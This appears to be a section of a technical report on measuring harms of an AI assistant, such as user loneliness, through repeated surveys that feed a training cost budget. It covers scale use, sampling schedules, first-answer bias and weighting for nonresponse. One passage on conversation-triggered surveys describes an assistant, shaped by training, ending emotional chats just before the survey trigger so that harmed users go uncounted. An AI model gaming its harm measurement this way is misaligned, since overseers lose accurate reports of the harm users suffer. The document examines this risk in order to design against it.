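Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, adjust for differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone. They showed people circles in different shades of grey and asked how dark each one was on a scale of 0 to 100. Other questions described a situation, such as having a poor memory, and asked people to rate it. If one person rates the same circles higher than other people do, the difference comes from how they use the scale, or possibly from how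 their screen displays the shades.

Their model gives each person two numbers:

Y = a + bU + E

Here U is the person's state on the average respondent's scale. The "shifter" a moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the "stretcher" b spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose the cutoff for harm is 70. A user with a = −20 and b = 1.4 whose true loneliness is 65 answers 71 and counts as harmed. Another user with a = 15 and b = 0.7 is lonelier, at 75, but answers 67.5 and doesn't count as harmed.

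In a sample of 3,358 American online workers, people who gave higher ratings to the shapes also rated their own lives slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation between people's ratings of their own lives and of the described situations was 0.39, but that may be inflated because people fill in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one subject to another, so ratings of grey circles can correct for much, but not all, of the variation in scale use in a loneliness survey.

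Removing both scale-use differences and random error cut the variance in wellbeing across people by more than half. A budget that limits the share of people past a cutoff is very sensitive to this. If answers follow a bell curve with 5% past the cutoff, halving the variance around the same average leaves 1% past it, so four-fifths of the apparent harm in that example comes from how people answer.

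The correction works better for groups than for individuals. With only a few calibration questions per person, estimates of a and b are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and correlations instead of individual scores. A developer could correct Ĵ_C, the estimate used to update the multiplier, by also assuming something about the shape of the distribution. But this would not correct the labels on individual users that training needs to identify harmful replies.

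Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati reviewed the paper very favourably for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an interim evaluation published before a revised version. According to The Unjournal, Kaiser asked for more diverse and reliable samples. This matters here because paid survey workers may answer more consistently than people tapping through a check-in.

### Standards that shift over time

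The same person can also change how they use a scale. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical person who rates their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and then learns from an experience how much better life can be. Their 8 out of 10 is now more like 8 out of 50. A survey would record a large drop even though nothing got worse.

An assistant could plausibly cause such shifts in either direction. A user who talks every night to an assistant that is always patient may start to find their friends inattentive and report more loneliness, even though the friendships haven't changed. Another user may get used to seeing nobody and report less loneliness. The first change may not be only an error, since becoming dissatisfied with one's friends is arguably a harm. The second is more dangerous for a budget because the measured cost falls while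 the person becomes more isolated.

Benjamin and colleagues found some evidence that people's scale use is only partly stable. Over a median gap of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shifters did. Some of the change may reflect passing moods rather than lasting changes in standards, but either way, a baseline from two months ago is a poor correction for today's answers.

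Questions about countable things help most. "On how many days last week did you talk with a friend for ten minutes or more?" leaves little room for people's standards to shift, though it measures contact rather than loneliness. The developer can also repeat the calibration questions periodically, or ask people to re-rate the start of the month by their current standards, although re-rating introduces memory errors. A comparison group reveals shifts that affect everybody, but it can't distinguish a shift in standards caused by the assistant from a real change in loneliness.

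### Answers give an order, but costs need distances

Even when survey answers are honest and stable, the developer must still convert them into costs. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 means more discomfort than a 3, but the answers don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. The developer has to choose the size of each step, and that choice can determine which policy looks better.

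Suppose a survey scores discomfort from 1 to 5. Under policy A, everyone answers 3. Under policy B, 60% answer 2 and 40% answer 4. If the cost equals the answer, the average cost is 3 under A and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 under B, so B's is lower. If each step up the scale doubles the cost, so that the five answers have costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same answers give an average cost of 4 under A and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 under B, so A's is lower.

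| Cost of answers 1 to 5 | Policy A | Policy B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.8 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 4.4 | A |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (harmed from 3 up) | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (harmed from 4 up) | 0 | 0.4 | A |

The last two rows use a cutoff, as the weekly check-in does. A cutoff needs only the order of the answers, but the ranking still depends on where the cutoff is placed, because it counts only the step across that point and ignores all the others.

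Comparing medians avoids the problem because stretching the scale never changes which answer is in the middle. The median is 3 under A and 2 under B. But the median doesn't reflect the 40% of users who answered 4, the people the budget is supposed to protect.

To find out whether the distances matter, the developer can compare the policies' shares of users at or above each possible cutoff. If one policy has a lower share at some cutoffs and never a higher one, its cost is lower under any set of costs that rise with the answer. Here B has a lower share at or above 3 but a higher share at or above 4, so the ranking depends on the costs the developer chooses. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) addresses the same problem for statistical results about happiness.

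### The dispute over averaging

Economists have argued for years about whether survey answers can be averaged, mostly answers about happiness. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two conditions for averaging them. The steps between numbers on the scale have to be equal for each person, and the same number has to mean the same thing for different people and at different times. Economists mainly dispute the first condition.

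Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that researchers can almost never tell from answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" which of two groups is happier on average. The usual statistical models assume that happiness follows a bell curve, and Bond and Lang show that these models can't settle the ranking unless both groups have exactly the same spread. For example, if group 1 has an average happiness of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and group 2 has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, group 1 looks happier. Replacing every value h with e^h keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, and this reverses the ranking. The average of e^h for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 2.01 for group 1 and 2.05 for group 2. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research,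 and the conditions for a firm ranking weren't met in any of them.

The usual reply is that an objection to every possible scale proves too much. Some ways of stretching a scale are more believable than others, so we need evidence of how people use the numbers. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether the numbers predict what people do. It used decades of survey data from Britain, Germany and Australia to compare people's satisfaction in one year with whether they moved house, left a partner, changed jobs or went to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted behaviour better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status, though often narrowly. The chance of leaving also fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose, with some curvature.

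This is good evidence that the answers carry information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. A straight-line relationship between answers and behaviour implies one between answers and feelings only if behaviour responds evenly to feelings. It may not. For example, people may put up with a bad job for a long time and then leave abruptly.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured the gaps between answers more directly. They asked people in Britain and the United States to place the answers 0 to 10 of a life-satisfaction question along a line, spaced to match how they had understood the scale. They then computed an unevenness score C, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation possible. C ranges from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole line. The average was 0.17, and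 about 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their real height, gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24.

They also reran about 28,500 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign if the scale could be stretched in any way, which supports Bond and Lang. With realistic stretching, only about 25% could change sign, and almost none of the main results that had been statistically significant at the 5% level. But the relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, changed a lot even with realistic stretching. Kaiser wrote or co-wrote most of these replies, so they are not fully independent of one another, but the replication is far larger than anything on the other side.

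The result is less reassuring for a developer than for an economist, who often wants only the direction of an effect. A developer also needs its size, because the multiplier moves in proportion to Ĵ_C − d and training weighs some harms against others. In the discomfort example, even the direction could be wrong, because the ranking of A and B reverses if the step from 3 to 4 is more than one and a half times the step from 2 to 3. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, this can happen on a scale with C of only 0.08, and the average they found was more than twice that.

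The doubling costs have a C of 0.41, which very few people in Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment came close to. The costs may still be right, because the experiment measured how far apart the answers feel, whereas a cost also has to reflect how much each level of discomfort matters. A developer can believe that the felt steps are equal and still assign a much higher cost to the last one, because they judge severe loneliness to be worse than several mild cases. Surveys can't settle that judgement, so the developer has to make it openly.

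### What the designer has to record

The developer should record the exact wording, the answer options, the question order and every translation, along with the versions it tried and rejected. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. They also report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose "good for the world" because it correlated with other measures of misinformation. A developer under pressure to ship could just as easily search for wording that keeps the assistant under 5%.

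The reference period is the time a question covers. "Do you feel lonely?" doesn't specify one, so one user answers about tonight and another about the past year. The period should also match how often the survey runs. If a weekly survey covers the past two weeks, one bad week can count twice in the cost signal. Answers about longer periods also rely more on memory.

The developer has to choose the mapping from answer to cost before setting the budget, because a limit is meaningless without its units. In the discomfort example, a limit of 2.9 with linear costs allows B and rules out A, while a limit of 4.2 with doubling costs does the opposite. Recording the results under two or three defensible mappings is also useful. If the assistant meets its budget under one and badly exceeds it under another, the developer should know before training on either.

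Finally, the designer has to decide whether to compare each person with their own baseline, for instance by counting users whose loneliness score has risen by 10 points or more since they joined. This is fairer to an assistant whose users were lonely before they arrived. It removes the stable part of the shifter a, but not the stretcher b. If two users both become 10 points lonelier, one with b = 1.4 reports a rise of 14 and counts as harmed, while one with b = 0.7 reports a rise of 7 and doesn't. Subtracting two reports also combines their random errors, so some people will pass the threshold only because they answered the first survey on an unusually good day. Someone who joins at the top of the loneliness scale can never register as worse off, so a baseline rule needs a separate count of the people who started there.

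## Deciding when and how often to ask

Surveying a user several times reduces the effect of random error in any one answer, but each extra survey tries their patience, and repetition changes their answers. The schedule also determines which harms a survey can detect.

### Random, fixed and triggered prompts

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, when Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago gave people pagers that beeped at random moments. At each beep, the person wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. This method became known as experience sampling, though health researchers often call it ecological momentary assessment. Phones now send the prompts.

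A developer can send prompts at random moments, at fixed intervals or after particular events. Random timing is common in research. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols in Children and Adolescents* (Wen, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 studies with timed prompts, and 31 of them sent the prompts at random times within set windows.

Prompts sent at random times sample all of a person's waking hours, including those away from the assistant. If a user reports feeling lonely at 10% of these prompts in March and 25% in May, they are probably spending more of their time lonely. But a few random prompts a month will usually miss a severe but brief harm, such as two terrible evenings.

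Fixed intervals make a slow rise in loneliness easier to see because every reading covers the same stretch of time. People can also plan for them. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) combined 79 studies of severe mental disorders and found that people answered a larger share of prompts when the times were fixed. But a survey sent every Sunday evening measures how people feel on Sunday evenings. This may be a poor guide to how lonely they are overall, though it can still show a trend.

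Prompts triggered by events, such as the end of a long conversation, are best for connecting a survey answer to particular replies, which helps with the credit-assignment problem. But they collect nothing on days when the user doesn't open the app, so they can miss harm that happens away from the chat.

### Today's feelings and the remembered week

Describing a week takes many answers to "How lonely do you feel right now?" but only one to "How lonely have you felt this week?", though the second question relies on memory. The best-known evidence of errors in this kind of recall comes from a 1996 medical study, in which Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman compared patients' pain during a colonoscopy with their later memories of it. The memories mostly reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly reflected how long the procedure had lasted.

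Loneliness over a week differs from pain over half an hour, so the size of the error may not be the same. But if people neglect duration in a similar way, retrospective questions will underestimate harm that accumulates over time. A user who was lonely one evening a week in March and five evenings a week in May, and equally lonely each time, might give much the same weekly answer in both months. A daily yes/no question would detect the change. Asking how many days the person felt lonely is a compromise that at least directs their attention to duration.

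Momentary reports avoid recall error only if people answer at the time. Wen and colleagues note that participants with paper diaries sometimes filled in all the entries at once, inflating the apparent response rates. An app can prevent late entries by closing each prompt after an hour or two.

### How many people keep answering

Researchers call the share of prompts that participants answer "compliance", and it is usually high. *Understanding health behaviours in context* gives an average of 81.4% across 348 estimates from adults in non-clinical samples. Wen and colleagues found 78.3% among young people. Henry, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, report that most earlier meta-analyses also found rates close to 80%, including one of 496 studies by Cornelia Wrzus and Andreas Neubauer. Compliance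 can be much lower in individual studies. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 adults in four European countries answered 63.4% of their prompts, which arrived about 11 or 12 times a day for nine days.

These averages leave out everyone who never joined. Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, invited 1,259 Spanish students to answer four prompts a day for two weeks. All of them had already completed a longer survey, so they were fairly willing to begin with, but only 62.1% took part. Those who did answered 76.9% of their prompts on average, so the researchers received about 48% of the answers they would have had if everyone invited had answered every prompt.

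Users of a commercial assistant are only loosely similar to these volunteers. They came for help with something and can dismiss the question with one tap. They also aren't paid to answer, and Vachon and colleagues found better compliance in studies with higher incentives. No AI developer appears to have published how many ordinary users answer a repeated wellbeing question, so it is safer to treat 80% as an upper limit than as the expected rate. The effects of repetition on people's answers may apply to these users better than the response rates do, but most of that evidence also comes from students and paid survey-takers.

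### Frequent surveys and long ones

In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned students to three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, with either 30 or 60 questions each time. According to a summary by Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, the longer questionnaires felt more burdensome and reduced compliance, but the more frequent prompts did neither.

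Hasselhorn and colleagues ran two experiments with partly different results. In one, 313 students received either three or nine prompts a day for a week. Those who received nine found the study more burdensome but answered as large a share of their prompts. In the other, 282 students received either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. The longer version did not affect burden or compliance, but students who received it reported moods that varied less from one prompt to the next.

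For a developer, flatter answers are more dangerous than missing ones because they don't lower the response rate. If tired users drift towards the middle of the scale, fewer of them pass the cutoff for harm, and the multiplier λ falls. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small study in which researchers interviewed people after many months of prompts. The participants had coped with the burden by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral over time.

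Comparisons between studies are less consistent than the experiments. Vachon and colleagues found lower compliance in studies with more prompts a day. But among young people in clinical samples, Wen and colleagues found 89.3% compliance with six or more prompts a day and only 66.9% with four or five. Studies with different schedules also differ in their participants and payments, so the experiments deserve more weight. The experiments suggest that keeping each survey to a question or two matters more than whether it is sent weekly or fortnightly. However, they lasted only a week or two, and a developer might survey the same people for years.

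### Careless answers

Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues reported two figures for carelessness, neither of which is a good estimate of how many answers a developer should distrust. They flagged 0.86% of completed assessments because the student had spent less than a second on each question or had given the same response to all of them. This check might miss a student who tapped random answers slowly. They also classified 17.5% of participants as potentially careless. That group includes anyone who answered fewer than 25 of the 56 prompts, even a busy student who answered 20 thoughtfully, as well as people whose answers to related questions were very inconsistent.

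Fast answers aren't necessarily careless. In a daily diary study by Arslan, Reitz and colleagues (*Routinely randomise the display and order of items*), participants took about 5 seconds per question on the first day and 2 to 2.5 seconds after a month. Much of this speedup may come from familiarity with the questions. But Stone and colleagues cite a study in which the share of extremely fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in one week.

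An increase of that size could determine whether an assistant meets its budget. Suppose 4% of users are harmed and the weekly check-in asks one yes/no question. If 3% of users tap an answer at random, the reported share is 0.97 × 4% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 5.4%. If 8% do, it is about 7.7%. But if those 8% always tap "no" because it is the easiest button to reach, the reported share falls to 3.7%. The developer can estimate how many users answer carelessly by occasionally swapping the positions of the answers, or by adding a question with an obvious correct answer.

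### How asking changes people

Asking people about a feeling can change it. Someone who reports on their loneliness every evening may start to notice how many evenings they spend alone, or may decide to phone a friend. Some health programmes use this effect deliberately, for instance by having people monitor their exercise so that they do more of it. Stone and colleagues say that very few studies have examined how such changes develop over repeated prompts, so developers cannot know in advance how large the effect will be.

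The prompts themselves can also be unpleasant. Boemo, Socastro and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Experience Sampling Method Tool Integrating Momentary Assessments of Cognitive Biases*, asked students whether they had felt more nervous than usual while watching for the app's notifications. In a ten-day study with 135 students, those who had felt more nervous also missed more prompts.

To measure these effects, a developer could leave a random group of users unsurveyed for three months and then ask them the same question as everyone else. But this group would be answering for the first time, and people's first answers tend to differ from their later ones.

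### Why first answers run high

Researchers had noticed for decades that people report fewer symptoms the second time they take a survey, and usually assumed that the later answers were too low. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues tested this assumption by randomly varying when people started.

In the first experiment, recent law graduates kept a diary before and after the bar exam, while another group gave their first report later. A week after the exam, when most people had relaxed, the newcomers' morning anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary-keepers' on the same day. The late group had only about two dozen graduates, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. In a second experiment, students started on one of seven days, and each group's first reports tended to be high before becoming similar to everyone else's.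 Across the first three experiments, the median differences were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.16 standard deviations, with larger effects for negative feelings than for positive ones.

Later tests have produced conflicting results about how general the effect is. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, ran three experiments with 5,285 paid online participants. They recruited everyone for each experiment on the same day and randomly assigned them to answer either twice or only on the second occasion. First-time answers were 0.33 standard deviations higher than repeat answers for anxious mood, but only about 0.12 higher for symptoms over the past two weeks. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) reports combined effects between −0.05 and 0.14 across seven studies, with no reliable effect for negative feelings. Anvari and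 colleagues reply that this analysis compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, so real changes over time could have hidden the bias.

It is also unclear whether a new survey or a new question causes the effect. Arslan and colleagues showed more than 1,200 women a random selection of questions each day for up to 70 days, so some first saw the loneliness question well into the study. Across six questions, first answers differed from later ones by at most 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which suggests that a new question in a familiar survey doesn't cause the effect. But in one experiment by Anvari and colleagues, the anxiety questions were new to everyone and the survey was new to only half. That half didn't score higher, which suggests that the question causes it. The two studies may differ because the women in Arslan's rated themselves against how they "usually" felt, but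 a developer should expect that adding a question could restart the effect.

### When a launch makes harm appear to fall

Suppose a developer launches a new model and surveys all its users for the first time that week. Loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and 5% of users are truly past the cutoff for harm. If first answers are 0.33 standard deviations too high, 9.4% of users will score past the cutoff. In the second week the bias is gone, and 5% score past it. Measured harm falls by almost half, although users are as lonely as before.

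The error also raises the multiplier, λ. If λ starts at 1 and the step size η is 2, the first survey raises λ to about 1.09. The second survey's result is exactly on budget, so λ stays there, and training continues to give up usefulness because of harm that never happened. With the smaller bias of 0.12 standard deviations, the first survey's result is 6.4% and λ rises to about 1.03.

A simple check for bias in the first survey is to compare the first day's answers with the eighth day's, which fall on the same day of the week. Blozis (2024), in *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, uses this comparison in a large American diary study, where there was no reason to expect a real change. After a launch, answers may really change because people are getting used to the new model, so the comparison can't separate an improvement in the assistant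 from a bias in the first survey.

Staggered entry can. The developer gives everyone the new model on the same day but randomly assigns them to begin the surveys in different weeks. If harm stays at 5% and only the first answers are too high, the results look like this:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts surveys in week 1 | 9.4% | 5% | 5% |
| Starts surveys in week 2 | – | 9.4% | 5% |
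| Starts surveys in week 3 | – | – | 9.4% |

If harm had really fallen after the launch, the group that started in week 2 would have reported 5% on its first survey. The gap between new and experienced respondents in the same week therefore estimates the bias, if people who keep answering are similar to those who stop.

Shrout and colleagues suggest discarding first reports or giving people some practice beforehand. Arslan and colleagues consider this wasteful and prefer to randomise the schedule, estimate the bias and subtract it. Discarding one report loses little data for a developer who will collect dozens from each user, but at least half the data for one who surveys each person only once or twice.

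The same bias can distort a limit set relative to a reference policy. If users of the old model have answered surveys for a year and users of the new model have just started, the new model could look 4.4 points worse even if the two models are equally harmful. Both groups need to have answered the same number of surveys.

### Spending four prompts a month

Suppose a developer is testing a model on 2,800 users and allows an average of four prompts per user in a 28-day month, or 11,200 in total. Each prompt asks one question that classifies the user as harmed or not harmed. The developer can spend the allowance in three ways:

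- **Daily bursts.** Each user answers on four days in a row and then has 24 days off. A quarter of the users have their burst each week.
- **Weekly check-ins.** Every user answers every Sunday.
- **Random rotation.** Each day, the developer draws 400 users at random, regardless of when they last answered.

All three plans collect 2,800 answers a week if everyone responds, but repeated answers from the same person add less information than answers from different people. If n users each answer m times and any two answers from one person have a correlation of ρ, then the collection is worth

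n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

answers from separate people. Suppose ρ is 0.7 for answers in the same week. The bursts produce 700 × 4 = 2,800 answers a week, but these are worth only 2,800 / 3.1, or about 900. The margins below are 95% intervals around a weekly estimate when the true share harmed is 5%.

| Plan | Margin | Delay | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily bursts | ±1.4 points | New estimate every week, but 24-day gaps for each user | Four days in a row, then a long rest |
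| Weekly check-ins | ±0.8 points | Up to a week | Light but constant |
| Random rotation | ±1.0 points | One day for a large increase | Uneven |

Weekly check-ins give the best weekly estimate, but the developer won't see a Monday increase in harm until Sunday. The rotation gives a new estimate every day, but with a margin of ±2.1 points, so only a large increase shows up quickly. It also leaves the number of prompts each user gets to chance. In a typical month, about 37 users receive no prompts and about 100 receive eight or more, unless the developer sets a cap. Bursts give the least precise estimate for the whole group, but they are the only plan that reliably distinguishes someone who had one bad day from someone who felt bad four days in a row.

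These margins assume that everyone answers. If a random 60% do, the margin for the weekly check-in grows from ±0.8 to about ±1.0 points, so an estimate of 5.9% would not show that the assistant had exceeded its budget. The margin also widens if the developer splits the prompts among several harms. As in the design Arslan and colleagues used, each user could receive a randomly chosen question about loneliness, dependence or overtrust. Each survey would still take one tap, but the weekly margin for each harm would be about ±1.4 points if everyone answered.

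A developer with a million users has much less need to survey anyone often enough to tire them. Surveying a random 1% of users each week gives 10,000 answers and a margin of about ±0.4 points, and reaches each person roughly once every two years. But nearly every answer would be a person's first, and first-answer bias might keep the estimate permanently too high when it is checked against an absolute limit of 5%. The developer also couldn't tell whether a particular user was getting worse. It would be sensible to combine a sparse random sample of all users, used for the budget, with a smaller group of volunteers who answer weekly, so that the developer can follow individuals and estimate the first-answer bias.

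### Prompts triggered by the conversation

People seem more likely to answer prompts triggered by an event than prompts sent at random or fixed times. In the European study of 626 adults, activity trackers triggered some surveys after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking. The odds of a response were about a fifth lower for randomly timed surveys than for the triggered ones. *Understanding health behaviours in context* also found somewhat higher compliance with event-based prompts than with fixed ones.

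An assistant helps determine how long a conversation lasts and what it is about, so training can change which users are surveyed. Suppose a survey appears after any conversation longer than 30 minutes. In one week, 100 users have such a conversation, and 20 of them report harm. Training then makes the assistant end emotional conversations a little sooner. Fifty of the 100 users, including 15 of the 20 who were harmed, now finish at 28 minutes and never see the survey. Of the 50 who still see it, five report harm. The reported rate has fallen from 20% to 10% and the number of reports from 20 to five, although all 20 people are as badly off as before.

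This can happen without the model intending to avoid the survey. Switching from a count to a percentage doesn't help, as the example shows. A percentage also falls if the assistant draws more contented users into long conversations.

For the cost signal, the developer should survey users on a random or fixed schedule, independent of the chat, and send the surveys by e-mail or phone notification so that they also reach people who have stopped opening the app. Event-triggered surveys are still useful for finding out which kinds of conversation upset people, but their answers should not enter the estimate that is used to adjust λ.

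## Correcting for people who do not answer

Many users won't reply to surveys, however well a developer times them. Some are busy, some are tired of surveys, and some may stay silent because of the harm the developer wants to measure.

### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of answering depends on. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023), a study of missed experience-sampling prompts, illustrates the usual categories with everyday cases.

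Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of answering has nothing to do with the user, for example when an app sometimes crashes at random. The remaining answers are then still a fair sample.

Answers are *missing at random* when the chance of answering depends only on things the developer has recorded about the user. The name is misleading, because some users can be more likely to answer than others. Older users might answer less often, for example. If lonely users are as likely to answer as other users of the same age, a developer who knows everyone's age can correct the estimate.

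Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance of answering still depends on what the answer would have been, even after the developer accounts for everything on record. For example, a user might skip a question about mood because they are in a bad mood, or one about loneliness because they are too lonely to bother.

A developer can show that recorded facts such as age predict who doesn't answer, but showing that nothing else does would require the missing answers. *Origins of Face-to-face Interaction with Kin in US Cities* (2023), which relies on a survey with a 40% response rate, acknowledges that no test can rule out bias in something researchers never observed for nonrespondents.

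### How silence changes the average

Let c be 1 for a user who was harmed this week and 0 for anyone else, and let p be the user's response propensity. Assume for now that everyone who answers does so accurately. Each user contributes to the results in proportion to their chance of answering, so in a large survey the average cost among respondents is close to

E[pc] / E[p]

The covariance of p and c measures whether they rise and fall together, and is defined as Cov(p, c) = E[pc] − E[p]E[c]. Replacing E[pc] with E[p]E[c] + Cov(p, c) and subtracting the true average, E[c], leaves

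bias = Cov(p, c) / E[p]

*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits the link between this covariance and the bias to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem. If harmed users answer less often than others, the covariance is negative and the survey understates the harm.

Suppose a developer surveys 100,000 users, of whom 10% are harmed. Harmed users answer 10% of the time and the others 30%. The developer receives 1,000 answers from harmed users and 27,000 from the rest, so 3.6% of respondents are harmed. The formula gives the same result. Average propensity is 0.28 and the covariance is 0.01 − 0.28 × 0.10 = −0.018, so the bias is −0.018 / 0.28, or −6.4 percentage points. The assistant harms twice as many people as its 5% budget allows, but the measured rate is below the budget, so the multiplier falls.

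A higher response rate doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. If reminders double everyone's chance of answering, to 20% for harmed users and 60% for everyone else, the developer gets 56,000 answers and 3.6% of them still come from harmed users. Reminders reduce the bias only if they raise the harmed users' response rate by a larger proportion than everyone else's. If they add 20 percentage points to each rate instead, giving 30% and 50%, the estimate rises to 6.3%.

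Treating a missing answer as zero cost makes the error worse. The developer then divides the 1,000 reports of harm by all 100,000 users and gets 1%. The mistake is easy to make in training code, where a step without a label may keep a default cost of 0. With this method, anything that discourages people from answering also lowers the measured cost. If half as many people answered, the estimate would fall to 0.5%.

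*Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures* shows that it can be wrong to treat silence as an absence of harm. Participants were supposed to report unpleasant sounds and smells through an app whenever they noticed them. When researchers later questioned people who had never sent a report, 11 of 27 with environmental sensitivities and 5 of 40 without them said they had had at least one unpleasant exposure. The most common reason for not reporting was forgetting. A check-in prompts people, so forgetting should be less of a problem, but recording a missing answer as zero harm would be just as unfounded.

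### Giving reluctant users more weight

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. If only one in ten people similar to a respondent answer the survey, that respondent's answer counts ten times, so that it also represents the nine who did not answer.

The developer first needs a record of everyone who received the survey, including those who ignored it. It then fits a model that predicts from recorded features, such as age or past use, whether each person answered. The model gives each user an estimated propensity p̂, and the developer averages the answers with weights of 1/p̂:

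Ĵ_C = Σ (A c / p̂) / Σ (A / p̂)

Only respondents enter the sums, because A is 0 for everyone else.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) applies the method to a survey of researchers. The study had data on the field, publication and citation rates, academic age and previous AI use of everyone it contacted. It fitted a separate response model for each field, then capped the largest 1% of weights so that a few unusual respondents couldn't dominate the result.

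In the running example, weighting by the true propensities recovers the true harm rate of 10%. Each harmed respondent counts as 10 people and each of the others as 3.33, so the 1,000 harmed respondents represent 10,000 users and the other 27,000 represent 90,000. Capping the weights at 5 lowers the estimate to 5.3%.

In practice the developer doesn't know each user's true probability of answering, because it depends on whether the user was harmed. Suppose the developer estimates it from the type of phone. Android users answer more often than iPhone users, but harm is equally common in both groups, and harmed users in both answer a third as often as the others. Then 3.6% of respondents in each group are harmed, and any weighting of the groups still gives 3.6%, even if phone type predicts quite well who answers.

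Weighting by features related to harm can also do little to correct the estimate. Suppose 60% of harmed users have recently cut their use of the assistant by half, compared with 20% of the others. This is a strong signal, but if harm itself keeps people from answering, weighting by reduced use raises the estimate only from 3.6% to 3.8%. Among users who cut back, the harmed ones still answer a third as often as the rest, and the weights can't correct for that.

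A more cautious version also predicts each user's harm from the recorded features, then uses the weighted respondents to correct the predictions. *On application of a response propensity model to estimation from web samples* (2019) explains that this estimate is unbiased if either the response model or the harm model is right. But when the unrecorded state causes users not to answer, both models are usually wrong, because respondents no longer represent silent users with the same features.

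Weighting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) examines a survey sent to more than 1.7 million US government employees. In 2022 about a third of them answered, and 31% of those were not satisfied with their organisation. The official weights, based on characteristics such as agency, age and supervisory status, raised the figure to 34%. But the share of dissatisfied respondents fell from almost 35% when the survey opened to almost 27% when it closed six weeks later. Auerbach argues that dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely to answer at any given time, so fewer of them were left to answer as the weeks passed. If so, only 20% to 22% of all employees were dissatisfied.

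Auerbach suggests that the weights made things worse because satisfaction affects the characteristics used to calculate them, such as whether someone becomes a supervisor. A developer who weights by usage runs a similar risk, since dependence increases usage and lost trust reduces it. The case also shows that unhappy people are sometimes the most eager to answer. When they are, the survey results could put an assistant over a budget that it actually meets.

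### TikTok's survey model

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses propensity weighting in a product. TikTok inserts short surveys into people's video feeds. One asks whether the user liked a recent video, and another asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. A model trained on the answers predicts how each user would respond to each video. These predictions have fixed weights in the score that decides which videos the user sees, so they act as a penalty rather than a budget.

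Some users are much more willing to answer than others, so Yu and colleagues trained a second model, the survey-submit model, on every survey TikTok showed. It predicts the probability that a user will submit an answer, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. When they trained the main model, they weighted each answer by the inverse of this probability. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of submitting counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 20% chance.

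Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the main model gave a higher score to a video that a user had objected to than to one that a user hadn't. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Weighting improved accuracy from 0.742 to 0.766 for disliked videos, from 0.753 to 0.781 for sexual content and from 0.785 to 0.796 for inappropriate content. Among the quarter of users least likely to submit an answer, accuracy for disliked videos rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model now works better for reluctant users.

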